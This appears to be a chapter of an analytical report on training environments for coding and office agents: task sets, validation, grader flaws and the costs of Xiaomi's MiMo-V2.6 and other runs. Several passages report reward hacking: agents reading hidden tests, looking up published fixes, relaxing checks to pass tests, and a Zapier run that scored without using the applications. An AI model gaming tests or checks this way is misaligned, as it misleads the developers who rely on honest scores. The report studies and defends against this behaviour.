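The other main route is to break a working repository. Any edit that makes a passing test fail is a potential task, since the agent can be asked to make the test pass again. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) made such edits in four ways: it had a language model rewrite functions or insert errors, applied mechanical changes such as removing a condition, undid old pull requests, and combined several bugs into one.

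About half of the candidates broke a test, which left 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories, including 2,277 from the data-analysis library pandas. Creating them cost $1,360 and took one author about 20 hours of manual work. Because all the bugs in a repository share one container, the environments fit into 295 gigabytes. Yang and colleagues estimate that the usual method of one container per task would have needed 50 to 150 terabytes.

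Planted bugs may not resemble real ones. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on successful rollouts from each type of bug separately, with equal amounts of data, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 9.2% of the tasks after training on undone pull requests, 8.8% after rewritten functions and 8.6% after mechanical changes, differences within the margins of error. It solved only 5.7% after training on errors that a model had been asked to insert. Zhao and colleagues found that SWE-smith's bugs are disproportionately simple logic errors, with few of the mismatches between components that cause trouble in large projects.

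*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) tries to fix this by training a model on real bug fixes in reverse, so that it learns to introduce the kind of bugs people make. Its bugs were judged more realistic in 56% to 61% of comparisons, modestly above the 50% expected by chance.

### From scattered datasets to one collection

These sets did not work together because each had its own harness, container conventions and grading scripts. In October 2025, Meta and Hugging Face proposed a shared standard called OpenEnv. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) explains that every environment that follows the standard accepts the same basic commands to reset, take a step and close, so a training program can swap one environment for another.

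Prime Intellect paid people to do the conversion. It says just over 30 researchers and companies contributed to its Environments Hub during a week-long trial before the August 2025 launch. Two months later, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) counted more than 400 environments and evaluations, with over 80 reviewed implementations. Bounties were $100 to $500 for simple jobs and $1,000 to more than $5,000 for difficult ones. *SWE-Swiss*, a listing on the bounty site Algora, offered $400 for converting an existing software training set, or $800 if the work also included the pipeline that generates the set. An entire public set could become usable for the price of one commercial task, but only because the set already existed.

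In July 2026, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* put 23 task sets behind one interface. It lists about 198,000 software tasks, 28,600 terminal tasks (such as repairing a server from the command line) and 137,600 search tasks (questions that need research), roughly 365,000 in all. The company also hosts about 135,000 ready-made container images. It rents out computing power, so it has a good commercial reason to give tasks away.

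The figure of 198,000 somewhat overstates how many tasks are available for training. It includes about 3,700 benchmark tasks, as well as bad tasks that Prime Intellect's checks later removed from some sets. Correcting for both leaves about 166,000 tasks, half of which are planted bugs from SWE-smith.

### What the checks removed

Prime Intellect's checks need no AI model. The first starts a task's container and runs the grader on the unchanged code. The tests must fail, since otherwise a model could get full marks for doing nothing. The second applies the maintainers' fix in a fresh container, where the tests must pass. If they don't, the system retries up to ten times to distinguish tests that fail occasionally from those that always fail. For some sets, a further independent run catches more unstable tasks. The company publishes the surviving tasks and a list of those it excluded.

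The agent works in the same container as the grader, so it may find the answer in any test file it can read. R2E-Gym's containers leave the tests readable, and those of Multi-SWE, a ByteDance task set in seven programming languages, leave the grading scripts and test changes readable. Prime Intellect removes these files during each rollout and puts them back only for scoring. The agent could also look up the real fix in the repository's history, so Zhao and colleagues delete every trace of later versions from it.

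This does not stop all cheating. Prime Intellect has seen reward hacking in its training runs and plans to move grading into a separate container that the agent can't access. Xiaomi searched for exploitable tasks when it trained its open model MiMo-V2.6.

The losses from validation varied enormously:

| Task set | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 80% |
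| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 53% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 15% |
| SWE-Lego (tasks from real changes) | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2% |
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1% |

The tasks excluded from Multi-SWE look defective, because they either failed with the known fix or passed without any edit. Most of those excluded from Scale-SWE are probably defective too, although some containers failed to transfer and others kept crashing on Prime Intellect's machines. These container problems may partly explain why Prime Intellect rejected 15% of the tasks when the doctoral students had rejected 6%.

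A large part of the 80% cut to SWE-rebench V2 may reflect a decision about which tasks were worth keeping, rather than how many were usable. Prime Intellect dropped whole programming languages in which many containers were broken, then removed unstable tasks. It calls the smaller versions curated subsets for RL. It also offers a nearly complete copy, *SWE rebench V2*, with 32,076 of the 32,079 tasks. The containers for the three missing tasks had disappeared at the source, and another 68 failed to convert on Prime Intellect's own platform, which the company describes as its own problem to fix. The OpenThoughts project lists a repaired version with 18,341 tasks on Harbor, a registry of task sets. If those tasks are sound, at least 57% of the original set is usable after some repair, compared with the 20% left after the cut.

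Whether a task works also depends on the setup it runs in. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview*, which draws on R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and the first SWE-rebench, counts only the tasks that are valid in its own setup. Another team running the same tasks should expect a different number to be valid.

### Correct repairs that fail the tests

All of these checks determine whether the maintainers' fix passes the maintainers' tests, so they can't show whether the tests would accept a different correct fix. Often the tests would reject one, and Prime Intellect gives examples that require a specific error message or internal function name. In the date library, the hidden test might require the message "invalid leap date", and a model that fixed the bug but wrote "not a valid date" would score 0.

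*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) distinguishes two ways this harms training. If the tests reject every reasonable repair, all rollouts score 0 and the compute is wasted. If they reject only some, the model learns to prefer repairs that match the hidden detail. Suppose four of eight rollouts fix the date bug correctly, but the tests accept only two of them. Under GRPO, the two rejected repairs get the same negative advantage as the four incorrect ones, so the update makes correct work less likely.

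Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven strong models on 300 of their tasks, found cases of this kind, and used a language model to label every task for suspected faults. Among tasks of similar size and language, the open model GLM-4.7 solved 34% of the clean ones and 6% of the flagged ones when given three attempts. The flags also cover other faults, such as instructions that depend on an outside web page, so narrow tests explain only part of the gap. As a partial remedy, each task comes with a list of the function names and formats that its tests require, which a developer can add to the instruction.

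Tests can also be too loose. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method for strengthening the tests in SWE-bench, partly by writing plausible but wrong repairs and then adding tests that reject them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had passed the original tests, or about 20%, failed the stricter ones. But stricter tests can easily reject correct repairs too. Before that evaluation, the SWE-ABS team had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 problems because they were tied to details of the reference fix. Some of the 2,184 failed submissions may still be correct.

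Models do learn from flawed tasks. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reached 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified by training on R2E-Gym tasks that its team had checked only to see that they ran. Bad tests make a public task less useful, but a developer with thousands of public tasks can discard the suspicious ones and still have enough to train on.

### An example run and its cost

To show that the collection works, Prime Intellect trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from Z.ai, on Scale-SWE. The run took two days on six servers with Nvidia H200 processors. If each server had the usual eight processors, that is

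6 servers × 8 processors × 48 hours = 2,304 GPU-hours

At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $6,900. Buying the 17,202 tasks in the checked version of Scale-SWE from a vendor would cost about $3.4 million at the lowest price of $200 each.

In the company's chart of the run, the pass rate on test problems ranges from 39.8% to 55.4% and apparently ends at 52.2% after about 1,000 training steps. If the lowest value came at the start, the model gained about 12 points by the end and nearly 16 at its peak. One run isn't enough to tell how much of the gain came from cleaning the tasks.

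An earlier run suggests that RL can substantially improve a model with far fewer tasks. Together AI trained DeepSWE-Preview on about 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym and raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 23% to 42% in 200 steps.

### How much the extra tasks helped

Zhao and colleagues provide the best comparison of task sets. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on successful rollouts by DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger open model. The smaller model scored 22.0% on SWE-bench Verified before training and 64.0% after training on Scale-SWE. With the same procedure, it scored 54.8% after training on SWE-Gym and 54.6% after training on SWE-smith.

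So a set of about 2,400 tasks from 2024 was enough for 33 of the 42 points. SWE-smith had 20 times as many tasks and did no better. Zhao and colleagues conclude that realistic data works better than a larger amount of synthetic data. That may be right, but although they used the same procedure for each set, they do not say whether they used the same number of rollouts, and Scale-SWE supplied 71,000. Having a stronger model to imitate seems to have mattered more here than adding more tasks to an already large set. RL might benefit more from a large supply of tasks.

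Between December 2024 and July 2026, the public supply of training tasks for software grew from 2,438 to about 195,000, counted before Prime Intellect's exclusions. The five checked sets in the table contain about 34,600 tasks, still 14 times as many as SWE-Gym had. A shortage can evidently end in less than two years, and for little money, if work in a field leaves records that a program can check. Those records had been public for years, so the growth also required AI agents good enough to install unfamiliar software.

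However, these tasks are mostly small repairs. The median task in SWE-rebench V2 changes 34 lines in three files, and each task has to fit into a single container, which excludes many systems that combine several services and databases. R2E-Gym is limited by design to fixes of at most 100 lines in five files, according to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*.

Engineers still write the long tasks by hand. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has only 20 tasks, written by 11 contributors, and each needed its own container, hidden grader and human-written solution. One task is to build a clone of the payment service Stripe. Such projects are much harder to mine from repositories, because developers normally build them over many pull requests and write the tests as they go. A repository therefore seldom has a single change that contains the whole project and a finished grader.

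## Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, an open training run with published costs

Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of consumer electronics and electric cars, used several of these public software sets in a much larger training run and published the costs. On 21 September 2026 it released two open-weight models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Pro scored 46 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of model ability. This was the best result for any open-weight model at the time, according to *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026).

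*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report by Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, covers the cost of the RL, how the team built its tasks, and the results of training a small model on about 7,000 publicly available tasks. This makes it the best public case for comparing environments, compute and the base model. But the team reports no run with fewer environments and the same compute, so the results can't show directly which input was the bottleneck.

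### Two models, one mix of tasks

Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters and Flash has 310 billion. Both are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (42 billion in Pro, 15 billion in Flash), so running them takes much less compute than their size suggests. Before RL, Xiaomi trained them on general text, images and sound, then "mid-trained" them on a mixture that included transcripts of agents at work, and then did a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

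Coding makes up 68% of the RL tasks, visual design 13%, general tool use (mostly office work) 12% and cybersecurity 4%. The other 3% train what the team calls context following.

The team drew its coding tasks from past pull requests, requests from Xiaomi employees, detailed specifications, and existing code whose functions an agent turned into tasks. It also used public datasets, including SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE, and tasks licensed from vendors. To create long-horizon tasks, agents repeatedly enlarged a task's requirements, added dependencies between components, and wrote tests for the result.

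The team also tried to catch tests that reject correct repairs. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and a second agent compared the results with the specification. If the second agent judged a repair correct but the tests had rejected it, the team reviewed the task. The reference fix also had to pass in eight repeated runs.

In each training step, the model attempted 1,568 tasks 16 times each, for a total of 25,088 rollouts. The average rollout took 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, well below the 500,000 that Mechanize's founders had predicted for advanced tasks by 2026. However, Xiaomi's average includes easy tasks, and the team penalised needlessly long solutions.

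Xiaomi sampled rollouts in groups of 16 and generally discarded any group in which all 16 passed or all 16 failed. This happens often on hard tasks. At a pass rate of 2%, only 28% of groups contain both a pass and a failure. The 25,088 rollouts in a step are those left after this filtering, and the team does not publish how many it discarded.

### What the RL cost and what it bought

The RL cost $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. Pro's run took less than six days, according to ClawBeat's *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (2026), a summary of an article in The Decoder. Pro's bill splits as follows:

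| Item | Share | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Producing rollouts | 43.8% | $1.14 million |
| Updating the weights | 43.5% | $1.13 million |
| Grading | 12.7% | $0.33 million |

At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier for Prime Intellect's example run, $2.6 million would pay for about 870,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 376 runs of that size.

Xiaomi also showed its spending live on a public web page. Partway through training, Pro had cost $806,349 after 12 steps and Flash $354,499 after 17, according to 爱范儿's *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026). Dividing by the number of rollouts gives about $2.70 each for Pro and $0.83 for Flash, including weight updates and grading. Flash falls within Ryan Greenblatt's range of $0.10 to $1, and Pro falls between that range and Mechanize's $7.50.

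The team tracked progress on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks. Pro rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during RL, and Flash from 48.7 to 65.7. The two models apparently trained on the same mix of tasks, so their scores allow a rough comparison of the base models. Pro started 9.7 points ahead and finished 6.9 ahead. But Flash after RL beat Pro before RL by 7.3 points, so $0.9 million of training more than made up for Flash having less than a third of Pro's parameters.

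Both scores climbed fairly steadily as spending rose. Under the earlier tests for a binding constraint, this suggests that compute was the limit, at least for coding, because the models still had tasks they could learn from. But the evidence is weak, because a larger or better set of tasks might have made the scores climb faster.

Much of the improvement over Xiaomi's previous model came before RL started. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 19.0 on DeepSWE, and the new Pro already scored 58.4 when RL began, so about 39 of the 54 points gained between the two generations came from earlier stages. The team doesn't break this down further, but mid-training and fine-tuning on agent transcripts are the obvious candidates.

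It also does not identify which models produced those transcripts, and their source is disputed. 财新网's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reported that on 10 September Anthropic accused several Chinese labs, including Xiaomi, of misusing user data. According to ClawBeat, Anthropic accuses Xiaomi of "illegal distillation" from its model Claude. China's commerce ministry has rejected similar charges by American officials as baseless. If Anthropic is right, some of Pro's ability before RL came from a stronger closed model, and a developer with the same environments and $2.6 million could not reproduce the result without a similar source.

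The base model was expensive too. Xiaomi doesn't publish the cost, but it trained Pro on 30 trillion tokens before mid-training. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, gives

6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations

If each processor performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and costs $3 an hour, that comes to roughly $16 million, or six times the cost of RL. Anyone who starts from the released weights avoids this cost.

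The cybersecurity scores suggest that the base model matters more on some tests than on others. These are the final results, after a last round of distillation:

| Test | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | V2.6-Flash | V2.6-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | – |
| MiMo Cyber Bench (internal) | 0.0 | 77.2 | 80.2 | – |
| SEC Bench Pro | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
| ExploitBench | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 78.5 |
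| ExploitGym | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 30.3 |

Flash matches Pro on CyberGym and nearly matches it on the internal test, the two tests closest to the training tasks. On ExploitBench, Flash scores about half as much as Pro, which is about 30 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Training on many tasks of one kind apparently lets a smaller model catch up on that kind of task but doesn't close the gap on harder work. Xiaomi corrected what it considered flaws in CyberGym's environments, so its scores there may not be comparable with other labs'.

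### How Xiaomi built its office environments

An office environment here is a workspace of files plus a set of software tools. Companies don't publish their working files the way open-source projects publish code, so Xiaomi had AI agents make most of what it needed.

Agents first wrote local copies of the software. Each copy supports only a chosen set of operations and imitates how they change the stored data, what their output looks like and which errors they can produce. The copies run offline, and each rollout gets its own resettable instance.

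The system then filled the workspace. A planning agent decided which files and database records a scenario needed, using web searches to keep the details realistic. Other agents wrote the files and filled the databases in parallel, partly from real documents. A reviewing agent checked that names, totals, dates and references agreed across all of them, and the system repaired any conflicts before it created tasks.

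In an invented example, a travel agency disputes a hotel's invoice. The contract gives a 12% discount for more than 50 room-nights, the bookings database lists 54, and the invoice charges the full price. An agent has to combine all three to work out the refund. If another file listed 48 room-nights, there would be two defensible answers, and the grader would penalize rollouts that gave one of them.

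An agent wrote the tasks by exploring each finished workspace and adapting common professional jobs to what it found there. It also wrote a rubric of yes-or-no conditions. Code checks conditions with a definite answer, such as a database value or a file format, and a language model judges the rest. The team had the same model judge an item several times and compared judgments from different models, since disagreement suggests that a condition is ambiguous.

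Models of varying ability then attempted the tasks, and a reviewing agent read the rollouts alongside the scores. It loosened conditions that had rejected valid work and tightened those that had accepted incomplete work. The team added checks for changes to unrelated files and tested the rubrics on fake solutions that looked right but did not complete the task.

This process produced thousands of environments. At the market price of about $20,000 for a simple website replica, a thousand would cost $20 million, nearly eight times Pro's RL bill. But the comparison is unfair to the vendors, because many of Xiaomi's environments can share the same software copies and differ only in their files.

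The team describes no role for accountants, lawyers or other practitioners in checking the results, so some of the scenarios may be unrealistic in ways only an insider would notice. The scenarios still seem to have helped. On AutomationBench, an outside test of office workflows across several applications, the finished Pro scored 53.1, against 16.0 for its predecessor and 50.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

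### An agent that looks for ways to cheat

In early experiments, Xiaomi's models often passed coding tasks by finding the published fix. One model, assigned to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, installed a newer release and read the corrected source code. Another, working on the web framework Django, looked up the change history of the original bug report.

The team removed later versions from each repository's history, deleted build logs and other leftovers that could reveal the answer, and cut off network access. It then had a "hack agent" search every environment for ways to score without doing the work. The agent started with the tricks from the early experiments and looked for new ones. It found many that the team had never seen in training and that the clean-up had missed.

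After each round of repairs, the team ran the agent again. It repeatedly found further weaknesses, and they continued until it could not cheat in any environment. This test is only as thorough as the hack agent is clever, and the model in training did still find some shortcuts. Confirmed cases of cheating stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout the final run. That could mean up to about 500 of the 25,088 rollouts in a single step, but the grader set their scores to zero before the update.

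Xiaomi is at least a partial exception to CMLKevin and Sun's complaint about Chinese labs. It had an agent do much of the searching for leaks, which is probably cheaper than hiring auditors. A small developer could copy the method, although someone would still have to fix each leak.

### Spending more on the grader

Tests alone can't distinguish a clean repair from a messy one, so Xiaomi used an AI agent as a second grader for most coding tasks. The agent reads all 16 rollouts of a task together and ranks the ones that passed. This ranking changes how much the update reinforces each passing rollout.

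Suppose four of the 16 repairs pass. Subtracting the mean score of 0.25 gives each pass an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. (Xiaomi's formula leaves out the division by the standard deviation.) The grader finds two of the passing repairs clean and gives them a factor of 1. The other two also change unrelated code, so they get 0.5. To keep the total advantage of the passing repairs at 3, the algorithm then multiplies all four by

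λ = 3 / (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.375 + 0.375) = 4/3

The clean repairs end up with an advantage of 1.0 and the messy ones with 0.5, while the failures stay at −0.25. In practice, the team caps λ so that no rollout gets too much weight.

The team tested this on Flash with two smaller coding-only runs. Without the second grader, rollouts quickly became longer, more of them hit the length limit, and it was hard to keep raising the pass rate. With the second grader, the pass rate kept rising through step 52. The two runs probably drew on the same tasks. If so, the quality of the scores limited the first run, and more tasks with the same graders might not have helped much. Separate audits found that models trained without the second grader increasingly hid errors and relaxed checks to get past the tests.

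Xiaomi names long game development, scientific research and embodied intelligence (AI that controls a physical body, such as a robot) as areas where environments or graders are hard to design. For open-ended work of this kind, it fine-tuned separate "teacher" models on synthetic demonstrations, then distilled them into the final models together with teachers trained by RL. This is the clearest evidence in *MiMo-V2.6* that environments can be a bottleneck, because a company with thousands of GPUs used imitation when it could not score the work reliably.

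### What the released tasks did for a small model

The released package contains about 3,000 coding tasks, 2,000 web design tasks, 1,000 office tasks and 1,000 cybersecurity tasks. It also contains about 1,000 music composition tasks, which are not counted in the total of 7,000. Xiaomi released the graders, the training software and a set of simple harnesses as well.

Xiaomi also released a 9-billion-parameter starting model. The team made it by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on 77.4 billion tokens generated by MiMo. They then used GRPO to train separate specialists from this model for coding, cybersecurity, office work and visual design, each on the matching released tasks.

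The last two columns of the table give each stage's gain in points and its share of the total gain:

| Test | Original | After distillation | After RL | Gain from distillation | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 | 1.1 (18%) | 5.1 (82%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 | 12.6 (81%) | 3.0 (19%) |
| Internal coding test | 19.5 | 51.6 | 59.9 | 32.1 (79%) | 8.3 (21%) |
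| Internal cyber test | 5.7 | 31.3 | 47.0 | 25.6 (62%) | 15.7 (38%) |
| AutomationBench | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 25.3 (90%) | 2.8 (10%) |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 | 10.1 (39%) | 15.7 (61%) |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 25.9 | 35.2 | 38.0 | 9.3 (77%) | 2.8 (23%) |
| OfficeQA Pro | 9.0 | 19.5 | 24.8 | 10.5 (66%) | 5.3 (34%) |
| JobBench | 2.6 | 18.3 | 25.2 | 15.7 (69%) | 6.9 (31%) |
| Internal office test | 28.5 | 62.2 | 70.6 | 33.7 (80%) | 8.4 (20%) |
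| Internal visual test | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.4 | 2.3 (21%) | 8.4 (79%) |

On average, distillation added 16.2 points and RL added 7.5, so a little over two thirds of the total gain came from imitating a stronger model. RL added more than distillation on only three of the eleven tests.

The result on one of those three, SWE-bench Verified, depends partly on the choice of harness. The table uses a single harness, in which the original model already did well. When the team tested the models in seven harnesses, the original averaged 53.1 and the distilled model 62.3. In one harness the score rose from 36.4 to 63.9. Distillation had taught the model to cope with unfamiliar harnesses. A separate RL run across four of the harnesses raised the average to 65.7, so by this measure distillation accounted for 73% of the gain instead of 18%.

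The RL gains average 10.2 points on Xiaomi's own tests, whose tasks follow the same distribution as the training tasks, and 5.9 points on the seven public tests. The public figure is the better guide for a developer whose work differs from the training tasks. Some individual gains are uncertain. For example, the 2.8-point gain on AutomationBench comes from one attempt per task, so it could be partly luck.

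The order of the stages also matters. RL came second, after the first stage had already made the easiest improvements. But RL might have achieved less without the first stage, because a model that scores 2.6 on JobBench will fail every rollout on most of its tasks. The team did not report results for RL on the original Qwen model, which would have helped separate these effects.

Still, a developer who can get good transcripts from a stronger model seems able to get most of the way to a specialist agent without running an environment. Someone still needs environments to train the stronger model, since MiMo acquired much of its skill in Xiaomi's. Xiaomi does not list the transcripts among its releases. Other developers can start from the finished 9-billion-parameter model, but to repeat the distillation on a different base model, they would have to generate new transcripts with Pro or Flash.

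### Comparing the RL bill with the price of tasks

At the market rate of $200 to $2,000 each, 7,000 tasks would cost $1.4 million to $14 million. Pro's RL compute cost $2.6 million, so buying the tasks could cost from about half as much as the compute to more than five times as much.

This comparison is rough. The $2.6 million paid for training Pro on a larger collection of tasks, whose size Xiaomi doesn't give. Xiaomi used the 7,000 released tasks to train the 9-billion-parameter model, and hasn't published what that model's RL cost. Vendors' prices also cover expert labour and a profit margin, while Xiaomi had agents build many of its tasks and took others from free public sets.

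Comparing the costs of a single task avoids some of these problems. Each Pro rollout cost about $2.70, so a pass of 16 rollouts on one task cost about $43. The same pass cost about $13 with Flash. With Pro, it would take nearly five passes for compute spending to match the price of a $200 task, and more than 46 passes for a $2,000 task. The true compute cost was probably somewhat higher, because rollouts grew longer during training.

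The team's timeline covers 30 steps for each model. If the runs ended there, the updates used about 47,000 groups of rollouts, and buying that many different tasks would cost at least $9.4 million. Xiaomi may have reused some tasks and so needed fewer. But a lab that had to buy every task could easily have spent more on tasks than on RL compute, whereas the largest American labs spend more on RL compute.

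Xiaomi's spending on environments is unknown. *MiMo-V2.6* gives no figure for building and checking them, for the vendors' licences, or for the model calls used by the agents that wrote files, audited tests and looked for exploits. The published costs also seem to leave out preliminary experiments. In one, the team ran Pro's RL without freezing the router, which chooses the blocks of parameters, called experts, that handle each token. The share of barely used experts rose from 0.5% to 22% over the first 20 steps. If that run was full size, those steps cost about $1.3 million.

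The published costs also leave out salaries. Luo Fuli, who leads the team, described it as a few dozen people and said the research and engineering had been harder than for DeepSeek-R1, according to 新智元's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026). The technical report lists about 80 core contributors, and the team spent nearly half a year studying how far RL could scale. At an assumed $150,000 per person per year, employing 80 people for half a year would cost $6 million, more than the RL for both models together. Only part of that went into environments, but even a third would be $2 million.

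## Companies that train their own specialist agents on open models

A company that wants an agent for one job needs much less than Xiaomi did. Ramp, an American firm that sells corporate cards and expense software, took about 26 hours to train an open model to find figures in spreadsheets. It used Lab, a Prime Intellect service that supplies the processors and runs the training. *Prime Intellect*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, reports that users had run more than 10,000 training jobs on Lab by the time it became generally available in May 2026. Customers can rent the compute by the hour, but they still have to supply suitable tasks and a reliable way to score them.

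### Ramp's spreadsheet model

Ramp's spreadsheet editor includes an agent that answers questions and edits financial models. Ramp Labs' *Building Fast & Accurate Agents with Prime-RL Post Training* reports that this agent used 17.8% of its tool calls to open tabs, read cells and rule out irrelevant sheets. About three quarters of those calls were immediately followed by another read, which suggests that the agent often did not find what it needed the first time. Ramp gave this work to a smaller helper called FastAsk, which searches the workbook and returns only the answer. FastAsk started as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token.

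Ramp trained its agent on artificial workbooks, filled from fixed lists of customers, vendors and products. Because Ramp generated the data, it knew the exact answer to every question. The workbooks came with 14 types of task, such as matching an invoice to a payment or adding up a region's revenue, each phrased in three ways. Ramp made some tasks harder by adding irrelevant tabs and removing helpful summary sheets. In matching tasks, it also identified 15–20% of the invoices by clues about the payment instead of by invoice number.

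In one task, the model must find the South region's net revenue from March to May 2025, in cents. It can list the sheets, read up to 1,000 cells at a time and run Python code, and it has 15 turns. Prime Intellect's *How Ramp Used RL to Beat Frontier Models at Spreadsheet Search* describes a successful attempt in which the model found a sheet of monthly totals, read three small parts of it and added up the figures in Python. It made five tool calls and read 513 cells.

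The grader is a short formula:

reward = 1.0 × correct + 0.1 × efficiency + 0.05 × brevity

An answer counts as correct only if it matches exactly, so a fast wrong answer always scores below a slow correct one. The two small terms also let GRPO learn from a question when all eight rollouts are correct, because the quicker ones still score slightly higher.

The run lasted 100 steps, with a batch size of 256 and eight rollouts per question. If the batch size counts rollouts, the whole run used 25,600 of them, about as many as a single step of Xiaomi's. Ramp then compared FastAsk with the original model and three of Anthropic's Claude models on held-out tasks:

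| Model | Correct answers | Time relative to Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| FastAsk | 66.25% | 1.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.88% | 1.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.38% | 1.60 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (original) | 56.25% | 1.34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.88% | 1.00 |

The smallest test that could produce all five percentages has 160 attempts per model. If the test was that size, FastAsk got 106 right and Opus 99, and a lead of seven answers could easily be luck. The gain over the original model would be 16 answers, which is more convincing but still uncertain. All the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, which suits a fast helper but probably understates what Opus can do. The speed improvement looks more solid, since FastAsk took 27% less time than Opus.

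The average reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.8 in the first 40 training steps and then levelled off for the last 60, so more compute on the same tasks would probably not have helped. Either the model had little left to learn from these tasks or it was too small to improve further. Finding out which would take a run with harder tasks or a larger model.

The starting reward of 0.2 means that at most a fifth of the answers counted as correct, yet the original model got 56% right on the test. The training tasks may have been harder or scored differently. Ramp Labs attributes most of the gains to properly formatted answers and fewer wasted turns. Some of the training therefore taught the model how to report a figure, which is useful in a product but easier than learning to find one.

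### How Zapier turned complaints into tasks

Zapier's software connects more than 9,000 web applications, so that a new sales lead in one can trigger an email from another. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes a set of office tasks that Zapier based on workflows that had drawn customer complaints about its agent service. Zapier grouped similar workflows and kept only their general shape, without any customer data. It then used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 to turn these patterns into tasks. Zapier released 600 of the tasks and kept more than 600 others private for testing.

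The tasks take place in simulated versions of 47 applications. In one example, a Zoom meeting and a calendar event clash at 2 p.m. The agent has to look up the company's priority rules in a spreadsheet, mark the less important meeting as rescheduled, and post a summary on Slack with both meetings' ID numbers. To make this harder, Zapier added other meetings with "PRIORITY" in their descriptions and one at the same hour that someone had already rescheduled.

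The grader checks only the final state of the applications and gives no partial credit. It also checks for unwanted side effects, so an agent can't pass by emailing everyone in the company. To check that the tasks were possible, Zapier gave models hints about which functions to call. With these hints, even small models scored around 80–100%. This is cheaper than having a person solve each task without hints, but a model could also use hints to complete a task that no real business would set.

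Zapier then ran RL on the tasks, mainly to test the grader. In one run, the model's requests to the simulated applications dropped almost to zero while its reward stayed flat, according to Prime Intellect's *How Zapier Turned AutomationBench Into a Continuous Agent Improvement Loop*. An agent can't do this work without using the applications, so the grader was rewarding something other than doing the work. The account doesn't identify the fault, but the grader may have given points for avoiding forbidden actions, such as emailing the wrong person, which an agent can earn by doing nothing. Zapier used what it learned from such runs to strengthen the grader.

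Neither account reports a specialist model from this work. Zapier's main contribution to other developers is the environment, since anyone can download the 600 public tasks and the simulated applications. In April 2026, the best model solved 9.9% of the private tasks. Five months later, Xiaomi reported 53.1 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

### An 11-hour run on 2,500 office tasks

NVIDIA and Prime Intellect built a larger set of tasks for the same kind of work and used it to train Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model that NVIDIA (2026) released on 15 October. The model has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* briefly reports that the companies trained it on 2,500 "verified enterprise tasks" with GRPO for about 11 hours on 128 of NVIDIA's GB200 processors. The model's score on AutomationBench-AA, a version of Zapier's benchmark,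 rose from 34.0% to 57.7%.

That is a large gain for half a day of training, but the starting model was already capable. According to NVIDIA's *Open From Data Center to Desktop*, NVIDIA had trained it on about 26 trillion tokens, then on 3.8 million examples, and then with RL in dozens of environments. Processing the 26 trillion tokens would cost roughly $4 million, by the same rule of thumb and assumptions about speed and price used for Xiaomi's model. As with Xiaomi's model, companies that start from the open weights get the benefit of all this training for free.

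Prime Intellect's summary doesn't explain who wrote the 2,500 tasks, what "verified" means, or how closely the tasks resemble the test. Without that last detail, we can't tell how much the model learned about office work in general. The score comes from the public part of the test, which anyone designing training tasks can study. A score on Zapier's private tasks would be more informative because they include additional measures to prevent models from overfitting to a few kinds of difficulty.

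Prime Intellect has trained on close imitations of a test before. *Post-Training Nemotron 3 on Lab* describes a set of artificial tasks that "closely mirrors" the telecoms part of a customer-service benchmark and reliably raises scores on it. If the 2,500 tasks imitate AutomationBench in the same way, the 23.7-point gain is probably larger than a company would see on its own workflows. The scores before and after training are also comparable only if the test conditions were identical. Sacra notes that Prime Intellect's own evaluation team has described benchmark scores swinging widely when prompts, agent software and time limits change.

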